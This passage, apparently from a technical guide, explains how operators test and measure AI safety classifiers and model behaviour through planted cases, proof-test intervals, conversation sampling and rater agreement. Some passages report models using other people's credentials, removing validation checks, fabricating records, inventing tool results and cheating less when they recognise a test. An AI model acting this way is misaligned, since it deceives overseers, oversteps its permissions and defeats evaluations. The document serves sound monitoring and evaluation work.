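The operator begins by building a set of test cases. For the example service, the set might contain 100 conversations with prohibited content and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Without the harmless cases, a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. At least two people should agree on the correct handling of each case before it is added. The set should cover every language and category that matters and include some long conversations, since safeguards can weaken over many turns.

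A test program then sends the cases through the live service from ordinary-looking accounts, using each route that a user could take. Sending them straight to the classifier would test how well it classifies them but would not test the rest of the chain. On the day the voice feature launched, a test voice conversation would have shown that the route had no classifier. The program keeps its own list of which conversations are tests, and it must not label them in any way that the service or the classifier can read, because they might then receive special handling.

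Next, the program compares what each test account received with the correct result. If they differ, the status records help to locate the fault.

| Result for a planted case | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Prohibited, delivered, no call to the classifier | The route was never connected |
| Prohibited, delivered, verdict "error" or missing | Timeouts, crashes or fail-open handling |
| Prohibited, delivered, verdict "safe" | The classifier's judgement, threshold or version |
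| Prohibited, delivered, verdict "block" | Enforcement |
| Harmless, blocked | Specificity, or a threshold that is too strict |

A fairly small test set can detect a large loss of sensitivity. At 90% sensitivity, the classifier should catch about 90 of the 100 prohibited cases, and at 45% about 45. Chance would typically move either figure by only three to five cases, so the operator would see the change on the first day. A fall from 90% to 88% would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. The harmless cases provide an even rougher check. At 99% specificity, the classifier should wrongly flag about one case in 100 if the cases are typical of harmless traffic. Deliberately confusing cases will probably produce more mistakes, so the result is not an estimate of specificity in ordinary use.

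The operator should also rotate the cases. Engineers who see the same failures every week may adjust the classifier until it passes those cases without improving on others. Their text may also end up in training data. If the service stores verdicts for identical messages to save time, a repeated case may return last week's verdict without running the classifier. But replacing every case at once makes it hard to tell a worse classifier from a harder set. A reasonable compromise is to replace a fifth of the cases each week and compare scores on those that remain.

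New cases should reflect how people currently use the service. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether older public conversations could predict problems in OpenAI's current traffic. The predictions were worst where current use differed most from the older conversations.

Finally, the operator must keep the tests out of figures about users. A hundred planted prohibited cases would add only about 0.5% to the example service's 18,900 daily flags, but tests can distort counts of rare events much more. If a companion-chatbot operator tested its crisis notice 100 times a day and forgot to exclude the tests, they could add as many as 36,500 referrals to its annual count. Test conversations should also stay out of training data and the pool for sampled assessment, and they must not trigger real consequences such as a call to the emergency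 services. A planted request that tests an AI agent's permission check should target a dummy file.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures, during limited internal use, that earlier evaluations had not captured. The company then built a new system to monitor its agents' whole course of action, and replayed the known misbehaviour through it to see what it would catch. This kind of replay tests whether a monitor flags misbehaviour in realistic cases, but not whether live traffic reaches the monitor.

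### How often to test

Protective equipment such as an emergency shutdown valve may sit unused for years, so a fault can stay hidden until the equipment is needed. Engineers look for such faults with periodic checks called *proof tests*. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, gives a formula for how the frequency of these tests affects undetected failure.

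Average share of time in undetected failure ≈ undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a failure can begin at any moment between two tests, so it lasts half an interval on average before a test detects it. Multiplying that duration by the number of failures a year gives the share of the year spent in failure.

Suppose that once every two and a half years, or 0.4 times a year, the example service's classifier stops catching anything and status telemetry doesn't reveal the failure. Each full day of such a failure lets through the 9,000 prohibited conversations the classifier would have caught.

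| Test interval | Share of time in undetected failure | Average time per year | Extra misses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1.7% | 6 days | 55,000 |
| Daily | 0.05% | 5 hours | 1,800 |

Testing daily instead of monthly removes almost all of this loss. Even when it works, the classifier misses 1,000 prohibited conversations a day, or 365,000 a year. Once the operator tests daily, making the classifier more sensitive would therefore prevent far more harm than testing hourly.

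These results depend on several assumptions. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* averages the probability of failure over the test interval and assumes that a failure is equally likely at every moment, however long the component has been running. The shortcut matches the exact average only when the failure rate times the interval is small. With yearly tests in this example, the shortcut gives 20%, while the exact calculation gives 17.6%.

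Software rarely fails at a constant rate, because updates introduce many faults. An operator should therefore run the tests on a schedule and after every change to the classifier, its settings or the routes into the service. The formula also treats a mechanism as either working or failed, but a classifier can fail partially, for example by losing half its sensitivity.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds that the simplified formula holds only if repairs are quick compared with the test interval. The fuller formulas in the slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) add the average repair time to half the test interval. If the example service tested daily but took two days to repair each failure, the classifier would be down 0.27% of the time, five times the figure in the table. The operator would at least know about the failure during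 those two days and could fail closed or switch to a simpler filter.

HSE also restricts the formula to equipment that faces a demand no more than once a year, while the classifier faces a million a day. The formula still gives the share of time that the equipment is broken, but that share means something different for the classifier. For an emergency valve, 1.7% is the chance that the valve is broken on the rare day when the plant needs it, and a test may well find the fault before then. The classifier is in constant use, so an undetected failure starts doing harm at once.

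The most important assumption is that the test finds every hidden failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption overly optimistic for many industrial applications, since creating a real emergency to test the equipment is often impractical or dangerous. HSE gives the example of a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year. With a full test every four years, the valve is in undetected failure 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect 0.009 of those 0.016 failures a year, lowers the figure to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%, because only the full test can find the remaining failures.

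The same thing can happen with planted messages, which are safe to send but cover only some of the ways a classifier can fail. Suppose they would reveal 70% of the hidden failures at the example service, and only a yearly review would find the rest. With daily tests, the share of time in undetected failure is then about 6%, not 0.05%. Switching from monthly to daily tests reduces that share by about one percentage point. Varying the test cases enough to reveal 90% of failures would reduce it by four. An operator with a limited budget should usually spend it on more varied cases before more frequent tests.

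### Planted cases and real behaviour

The variety of the test cases also determines whether a known-answer test would have caught the doubled base rate and halved sensitivity in the earlier example. If an engineer had set the wrong threshold, the score would have fallen at once because the classifier would have missed familiar cases too. But if users had found a new wording, the classifier would still have caught the old cases, and the score would have stayed at 90% until somebody added the new wording to the test set.

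OpenAI faces the same limit when it tests its models. *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed evaluations built around failures OpenAI has already identified. OpenAI supplements these with observations from training and real use, and with "auditor" agents that keep changing a task to find new ways for a model to misbehave. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones. When an audit exposes a gap in the evaluations, OpenAI turns the finding into a new fixed test. An operator could extend a set of planted cases in the same way.

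Even a test of the right problem may give the wrong rate, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This applies mainly to safeguards that depend on a language model's reasoning, such as an agent's response to a warning. A small content classifier that only scores text is much less able to recognise a test.

The December post draws on a comparison in Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They compared six models' results on a staged evaluation of whether agents respect warnings with the models' behaviour in similar situations in production. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the production cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the evaluation, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points,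 although one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested.

In 57.0% to 83.7% of the evaluation cases, the models remarked in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in production. But recognising a test doesn't seem to explain the gap by itself. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, performance didn't change significantly. Telling them the correct objective raised it substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. Infobae reports a similar pattern in the models' own guesses. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the task, presumably because it mistook a genuine warning for an attack.

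The experiment with stated objectives is better evidence of a cause than the correlation with guesses, since models may guess correctly more often on easier cases. The production gap is less certain, because Hsu and Arnesen could match the two sets of cases only roughly. Still, OpenAI reports that models that scored higher in the evaluation also tended to do better in production. A staged test may therefore help developers choose between two model versions even if its score is a poor estimate of how often either will fail.

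Other work found the opposite effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), a single sentence announcing an alignment test changed the judgements of models from 13 developer families. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier research in which the effect of test awareness differed between models in size and direction. An operator therefore can't correct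 a test score by a standard amount.

Building cases from real conversations should reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI has a new model continue past user conversations. Models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in production, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. The simulations also correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 categories of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of more than 1.5, compared with seven for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

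When a simulation tests an agent that uses tools, another model has to invent the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in them can reveal that the environment is artificial. A known-answer test in the live service can avoid this by letting the agent use the real tools on harmless data. But an account with no history, or a folder containing a single tempting file, could still look like a test, and OpenAI expects each generation of models to be better at noticing these signs.

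## Drawing a sample of interactions

A known-answer test can show how the example service handles 100 chosen cases, but not how often its users' conversations end in a serious fault. To estimate that rate, the operator needs a random sample of real conversations. The operator defines the population the estimate will describe, chooses a unit to count, draws units at random, records each unit's chance of selection, and calculates the rate with an interval for chance error. Judges also make errors, but for now we assume a perfect judge, who recognises every serious fault and never flags a sound conversation.

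### Views, users and messages

Social media companies used this method before AI companies did. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines *prevalence* as the share of content views that are of content that breaks the company's rules. Facebook estimated it by labelling a sample of content and calculating how much of it broke the rules. The company counted views rather than posts because it considered hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes far worse than hate speech seen ten times in half an hour.

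Facebook also had a *proactive rate*, the share of content it acted on that its own systems found before a user reported it. By 2021 that rate was above 97% for hate speech. But the rate could not show what the company was missing, as Facebook (2021) acknowledged. A classifier's flag count has the same weakness, but a random sample of views includes content that the systems missed.

Meta (2022), Facebook's parent company, estimated the prevalence of bullying and harassment in the third quarter of 2022 at 0.08% of views on Facebook and 0.04% to 0.05% on Instagram. Meta says it samples and labels content in multiple languages, from parts of the two sites that account for more than 90% of views. It excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. A chatbot conversation is more like those private messages than a public post, so AI companies are trying to measure the kind of material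 Meta's figures omit.

An AI company can count replies, conversations, users or, for agents, whole tasks, and the result depends heavily on which it picks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates by user and by message. Counting views would add nothing, because a chatbot's reply usually has only one reader.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
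|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For psychosis or mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. If the affected users write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows the signs. OpenAI would need the share of users to estimate how many people may need help, and the share of messages to estimate how often the model has to respond to such a message. We can't compare the two suicide figures in this way because the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

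The share of users also depends on the period measured, because different people are in crisis in different weeks. Over a year, it would be higher than 0.15%. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied 0.15% by ChatGPT's 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. This applies a rate from October 2025 to a later user count, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. It also warned that small differences in measurement can greatly affect figures for such rare events. The announcement gives no sample sizes or intervals for these prevalence estimates, so readers cannot tell how much of the uncertainty comes from chance.

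### Faults that build up over a conversation

Suppose a user of the example service believes that his neighbours are poisoning him. Over 40 replies, the model agrees with him a little more each time, until he stops eating. A judge who saw any one of these replies alone might reasonably pass it as sympathetic. If the operator samples single replies, the estimate will therefore leave out this kind of fault, however large the sample is.

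A fault confined to one reply, such as a wrong dose of medicine, shows up in a sample of replies at a lower rate than in a sample of conversations. If 0.1% of conversations contain one bad reply each and the average conversation has ten replies, 0.01% of replies are bad. The operator would have to judge about ten times as many replies as conversations to find the same number of faults, although each reply takes less time to read.

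Sometimes even a whole conversation is too small a unit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that emerge only across separate conversations, when an ordinary-looking request follows earlier signs of harmful intent. The company now has a model write short safety summaries of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in serious cases. To check whether this works in real use, a judge would have to read several of one user's conversations together, which could take a lot of reading and intrude on the user's privacy. NPR reports that one woman who died by suicide left nearly 1,800 pages of exchanges with ChatGPT, spanning several months.

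For an AI agent, the natural unit to sample is usually the whole task. A command to delete a folder may look routine unless the judge can see that the user told the agent 200 steps earlier to keep it.

In OpenAI's largest published sampling exercise, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, graders labelled only the final reply in each conversation. The researchers found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But if graders label only final replies, that finding is weak evidence about faults spread across several replies.

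### Random selection and known chances

The example service's gateway already gives each conversation an identifier. To select 1% of conversations, a program can combine each identifier with a secret key, hash the result, and keep the conversations whose hashes fall in the lowest 1% of possible values. Every conversation then has the same chance of selection, and staff can't influence which ones are chosen. Taking the first 10,000 conversations after midnight would be easier, but it would over-represent people who are up late and users in distant time zones. Conversations that users complain about are useful for finding faults but not for estimating how common those faults are.

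The chances need not be equal as long as the operator knows them. A random sample of 10,000 of the service's conversations would include only about 20 of the 2,000 in Welsh. To learn more about Welsh, the operator could draw 1,000 of those 2,000, a chance of one in two, and 9,000 of the other 998,000, a chance of about one in 111. Suppose the judge finds ten serious faults in the Welsh conversations and nine in the rest. Dividing 19 by 10,000 gives a rate of 0.19%, which is far too high for the service as a whole. The correct method counts each fault as one divided by its conversation's chance of selection:

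Estimated faults = 10 × 2 + 9 × 111 = 1,019, or about 0.1% of 1,000,000

If every reply has an equal chance of being sampled, a conversation with 50 replies is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply. An operator who wants a rate per conversation therefore has to correct for conversation length.

Results from a set of deliberately difficult cases cannot be corrected to represent average traffic, because nobody knows how likely each case was to be chosen. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the new GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had selected cases likely to produce bad replies and stated that error rates on them did not represent average traffic, so the result does not mean that the model failed 9% of users in crisis.

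OpenAI's later updates are mostly of this kind. The May 2026 announcement reports a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases in long conversations, again on deliberately difficult tests, and gives no new estimate of how common such conversations are. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its policies in roughly 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. These results are reasonable evidence that the models have improved, but they don't update the 0.15% estimate.

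### How much a sample can show

If a share *p* of conversations contains a serious fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is:

P(no faults) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At the example service *p* is 0.001, so the chance that a sample of 1,000 conversations contains no serious faults is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. An operator who judged 1,000 sampled conversations a day without error would find none on more than one day in three, even though 1,000 of the service's conversations end in a serious fault each day.

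A clean sample does rule out high fault rates. If 1% of conversations were faulty, a clean sample of 1,000 would turn up about once in 23,000 attempts. The usual upper limit is the fault rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. With 1,000 clean conversations the limit is 0.3%, so the service could still have as many as 3,000 serious faults a day.

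When the judge does find faults, the estimated rate *p̂* is the number of faults divided by *n*, and the standard 95% interval is:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*)

These intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of samples, provided each sample contains plenty of faults. With one fault in 1,000 conversations, the formula gives a range of −0.1% to 0.3%, which includes impossible negative rates. For small counts, the operator can use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least as many faults as the judge found. Its upper limit is the rate at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing that many faults or fewer. The last column below uses the exact interval.

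| Conversations judged | Faults expected at 0.1% | Chance of finding none | Upper limit if none found | 95% interval if the expected number turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Under 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 96,000 | 96 | Practically zero | 0.003% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The operator can also start from the precision required. To estimate a rate to within a fraction *r* of its own value at 95% confidence, the sample size is:

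*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*r*² × *p*)

For a rate of 0.1% and a margin of a fifth, the sample needs about 96,000 conversations. A margin of a tenth would take four times as many. Precision depends largely on the number of faults in the sample, and for rare faults a margin of a fifth requires about 96 of them. Common problems therefore need much smaller samples. If one conversation in ten contained an unhelpful answer, 864 conversations would be enough for a margin of a fifth.

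The size of the service has little effect on how many conversations the operator needs to sample. With ten times the traffic, the operator would still need about 96,000. The number falls only when the sample is a sizeable part of the population. For example, the operator would need about 87,500 to estimate the faults in one particular day's million conversations.

These calculations apply to faults that the judge already knows to look for. Noticing a new kind takes more data, because one odd reply may not look like a pattern. The researchers behind *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* assumed that their audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 sampled conversations. They then calculated the lowest true rate, θ, at which a new kind would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times:

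P(fewer than 10 appearances in *N* conversations at rate θ) ≤ 0.05 ÷ 10

The researchers divided the 5% risk of a miss by ten to allow for up to ten new kinds at once. This gave a limit of about 0.003%, or 20 expected appearances. For the same sample, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%, about a seventh as high. The assumption that ten appearances are enough has had little testing. The researchers support it with one past case, a fairly common misbehaviour that first appeared with the GPT-5.1 model and that their audit would have caught.

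Some harms are too rare for a random sample of practical size to catch reliably. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one. The researchers suggest drawing more heavily from conversations where failure is likely and then correcting for the unequal chances of selection, as in the Welsh example. This helps only if the operator can guess which conversations those are. In its summary of the work, OpenAI considers traditional targeted evaluations better suited to rare but severe risks.

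### Several conversations from one user

All these formulas assume that each conversation is an independent draw, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Someone who asks about the same medicine every evening may get the same wrong answer each time.

Suppose the operator selects 9,600 users and judges ten conversations from each, perhaps in order to see faults that build up over time. The sample has 96,000 conversations but contains less information than 96,000 independent ones. The *design effect* measures the loss:

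Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of conversations per user. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike one user's conversations are. It is 0 if knowing who the user is doesn't help predict a fault. It is 1 if either all of a user's conversations contain the fault or none do, in which case extra conversations from the same user add no information. With ten conversations per user and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 96,000 conversations give the same precision as about 50,500 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 20% to 28% of the rate. Restoring the original precision would take about 182,000 conversations.

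Clustering also weakens the evidence from a sample with no failures. If 1,000 sound conversations came from 100 users and ρ were 0.1, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.57% instead of 0.3%.

The operator can mostly avoid the problem by drawing conversations individually from the full million, since few users will then appear twice in a small sample. Another option is to select users and take one conversation from each. Each conversation of a user who had 50 that day is then one-fiftieth as likely to be chosen as the conversation of a user who had only one, so the operator must record how many conversations each selected user had and weight the results accordingly.

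Businesses and conversations can also be sources of clustering. A business that puts the same faulty instruction into every request can produce thousands of nearly identical faults, and replies within a conversation resemble each other because each builds on the last. There is no standard value of ρ, so the operator has to estimate it from repeated observations of the same users or customers. When a few users account for most of the sampled conversations, using the average number of conversations per user in the formula understates the loss.

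### Interactions that never enter the sample

An interval describes only the interactions that could have been sampled. The sample may exclude users who refuse to let a company use their conversations, users who choose temporary chats, and business customers with zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. It may also exclude people who run a model on their own computers, since they usually send its developer nothing.

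*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* shows how much these exclusions can remove. OpenAI's researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming tool Codex, and traffic from other companies' software that uses OpenAI's API. For technical reasons, they also dropped every conversation with an attached file, so the sample could not include a bad summary of an uploaded medical report. The researchers state that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

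A larger sample does not fix the problem, as a simple equation shows:

Overall rate = share included × rate among included + share excluded × rate among excluded

Suppose 20% of the example service's conversations cannot be sampled, and serious faults occur in 0.5% of those and in 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.18%. An operator who judged every available conversation would have no sampling error for that group, but would report a rate of 0.1% and miss more than half of the faults. The reported rate could instead be too high if the excluded traffic came mostly from businesses with routine requests. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so an operator should not assume that excluded conversations resemble the others.

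The users who opted out had good reasons to expect privacy, and an operator can learn something about their conversations without reading them. Status telemetry still counts those conversations and shows whether the classifier completed its checks. Customers with zero-retention agreements can judge samples of their own traffic and share only the totals. For models on private computers, the developer has to rely on tests and on what users choose to report. At a minimum, a published fault rate should list the kinds of traffic excluded and the share of traffic in each.

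### Forecasting faults from past conversations

OpenAI's researchers drew their sample partly to test whether they could use past conversations to predict a new model's faults before its release. They had the new model write the next reply in each conversation, and a language model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same checks to real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results from real traffic. The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

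| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
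| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with suicide or self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any sensible forecast would put them in roughly the right order.

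A harder test compares the forecasts with the simple guess that rates would stay the same from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this guess in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It did better where change was large, and was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, it correctly predicted that invented tool results would become about three times as common. An operator could reasonably use such forecasts as a warning of large changes, but not as precise estimates.

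Chance accounts for little of the largest errors. In a sample of 100,000 replies, chance would typically move a count of 127 up or down by no more than about 17%, but the measured rate of false statements was two and a half times the forecast. The forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which drawing more conversations would not have removed. They calculated that if the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

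Chance matters much more for the rarest categories. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 26 cases of unsafe help with suicide or self-harm, and the 95% interval for the rate would be roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. At GPT-5.2's rate of 5.1 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 would contain about ten cases. Chance could therefore easily produce the apparent improvement from 5.1 to 3.7. Estimating the newer model's rate to within a fifth would take about 2.6 million replies.

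The age and source of the conversations also affected the forecasts. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, from 1.75 with recent private data. The median category's rate varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions during that period may explain some of the variation. An operator who samples one week's conversations should therefore be cautious about applying the result to the following month.

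## Judging the quality of sampled interactions

The sample sizes above assume that the judge makes no mistakes. A careful rating procedure reduces mistakes, but the operator still has to measure those that remain and account for them in the estimate.

### A harmful reply with a clean status record

Suppose a user of the example service writes that she has a toothache and is taking two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets four times a day. The assistant advises her to see a dentist. A few messages later, she says she has caught a cold too and asks whether she can take a certain cold remedy four times a day. The assistant says yes, because the tablets are for her tooth and the remedy is for her cold, and suggests rest and plenty of fluids.

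Each sachet of that remedy contains a gram of paracetamol. Her tablets already give her four grams a day, the usual maximum for an adult, and the sachets would double her dose. Several days at that level could severely damage her liver.

The status records for this conversation show no faults. The classifier completed every check on time and returned "safe" because nothing in the text was violent, sexual or suggestive of self-harm. The service acted on these verdicts, showed no crisis notice, and stored the conversation.

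The operator's written criteria might include four severity levels: 0 for no fault, 1 for a fault that would waste the user's time, 2 for a fault that could cause easily corrected harm, and 3 for a serious fault, which could cause lasting injury or heavy loss. The judge rates what could reasonably happen if the user followed the advice, since the log doesn't show whether they did.

| Question | Judgement | Reason |
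|---|---|---|
| Are the reply's statements correct? | No | It treats the two medicines as unrelated, but both contain paracetamol |
| Does it take account of the whole conversation? | No | She had already given her daily dose |
| Does it include the warnings she needs? | No | It doesn't mention the ingredients or the daily limit |
| Is the tone suitable? | Yes | It is friendly and clear |
| How severe is the worst fault? | 3 | Following the advice would double the maximum dose |

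The operator should count level 3 scores separately, because in an average the friendly tone would partly offset the overdose.

The score also depends on what the operator shows the judge. The last question and answer look like harmless advice about a common remedy, so a judge who saw only those would probably give a 0. To find the fault, the judge must see the earlier message with the dose, and must either know the remedy's ingredients or be allowed to look them up.

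### Two raters and their disagreements

A second rater might give the same conversation a 1, perhaps because he didn't know what the remedy contains. The operator can find such differences by having two people rate part of the sample.

Raters need to work independently, since a rater who has seen another verdict tends to agree with it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had annotators label each case before they saw a program's label for it. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked a model's ratings against those of a person who could see the model's ratings, so they treat the agreement they found as an upper bound.

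The share of cases on which two raters agree is a poor measure when faults are rare. Suppose two people each read the same 10,000 conversations and each mark ten as serious, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 9,990 conversations, or 99.9%, yet half of each rater's serious faults are ones the other did not mark. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

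κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each marked ten conversations at random would agree on about 99.8% of the sample, so κ here is only 0.50. On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher ones as "almost perfect". For severity levels, a weighted version of κ penalises a disagreement between 0 and 3 more than one between 2 and 3. *Metric Match* (2026) lists other measures that researchers use to compare model judges with people, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which also works for more than two raters.

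When two raters disagree, they can discuss the case, or a third person can decide. A vote among three generalists could easily get the paracetamol case wrong, so the operator would do better to ask a pharmacist. The operator should keep the original scores as well as the final one, because frequent disagreement about the same kind of case suggests that the criteria are unclear. If the operator rewrites the criteria, the judges need to rescore some older conversations. Otherwise, a change in the fault rate may only reflect the new wording.

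Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises researchers to report how well human raters agreed and how the scores were combined. Arawjo also considers a model judge worthwhile only for qualities that people can rate with at least substantial agreement. If two people can't agree on what counts as a serious fault, there is no settled answer to check the model against.

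### People and language models as judges

The advantages of automatic grading are scale and consistency, according to NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes.

Models used as judges are not fully consistent. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when run again at a setting that allows random variation. Models also have systematic preferences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported early evidence that they favour long answers and, when comparing two answers, often favour the one they see first. An operator could adjust the scores for length, but longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested this adjustment on a set of machine-written summaries where people also preferred the longer ones, and the share of the best summaries that the method identified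 fell from 52% to 43%.

A change of judge can look like a change in the service. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that scores can move when a new model judges the same answers. An operator who upgrades the judge should therefore run the old and new ones on the same conversations for a while. Yang and colleagues also found that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated. For example, a model that doesn't know what is in the cold remedy will probably pass the paracetamol reply on all three votes.

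People can notice a harm that nobody wrote into the criteria, but they tire, and they don't always judge better than a model. Arawjo cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which language models outperformed paid online workers at judging empathy in text chats. The quality of human labels therefore depends on who provides them, which matters because the statistical corrections below treat those labels as the truth.

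### Accuracy by kind of error

A model can judge well overall and still be weak on omissions, the kind of fault in the paracetamol reply. Li and colleagues tested seven models as judges on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), in about 129,000 calls. In each call, the judge saw a question and two answers and had to choose the better one.

Li and colleagues built one of the benchmarks themselves. For 2,092 questions in fields such as medicine and law, they paired a correct answer with a flawed one in which GPT-4o had planted a single error. A quarter of the errors were invented facts, and another quarter were omissions of a necessary condition, such as a legal exception or a reason not to take a drug. The judges saw each pair in both orders, as well as a more polished version and one in which the flawed answer was about twice as long.

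| Judge | Accuracy on the full set | Invented facts | Missing conditions | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 97% | 86% | 95.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 94% | 93% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 91% | 94% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 92% | 92% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 81% | 95% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 80% | 94% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 67% | 95% | 61.0% |

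Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall but the worst at recognising missing conditions. GPT-4o-mini, the least accurate overall, tied for the best at recognising them. An operator who chose a judge by overall accuracy would therefore have picked the one most likely to miss this fault.

On a harder set of 139 pairs, Sonnet was right 76% of the time, but on only 37% of the 30 pairs with a missing condition. Llama did best on those 30, at 57%, but with so few pairs that is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The full set has 523 such pairs, so it is stronger evidence for the reversal.

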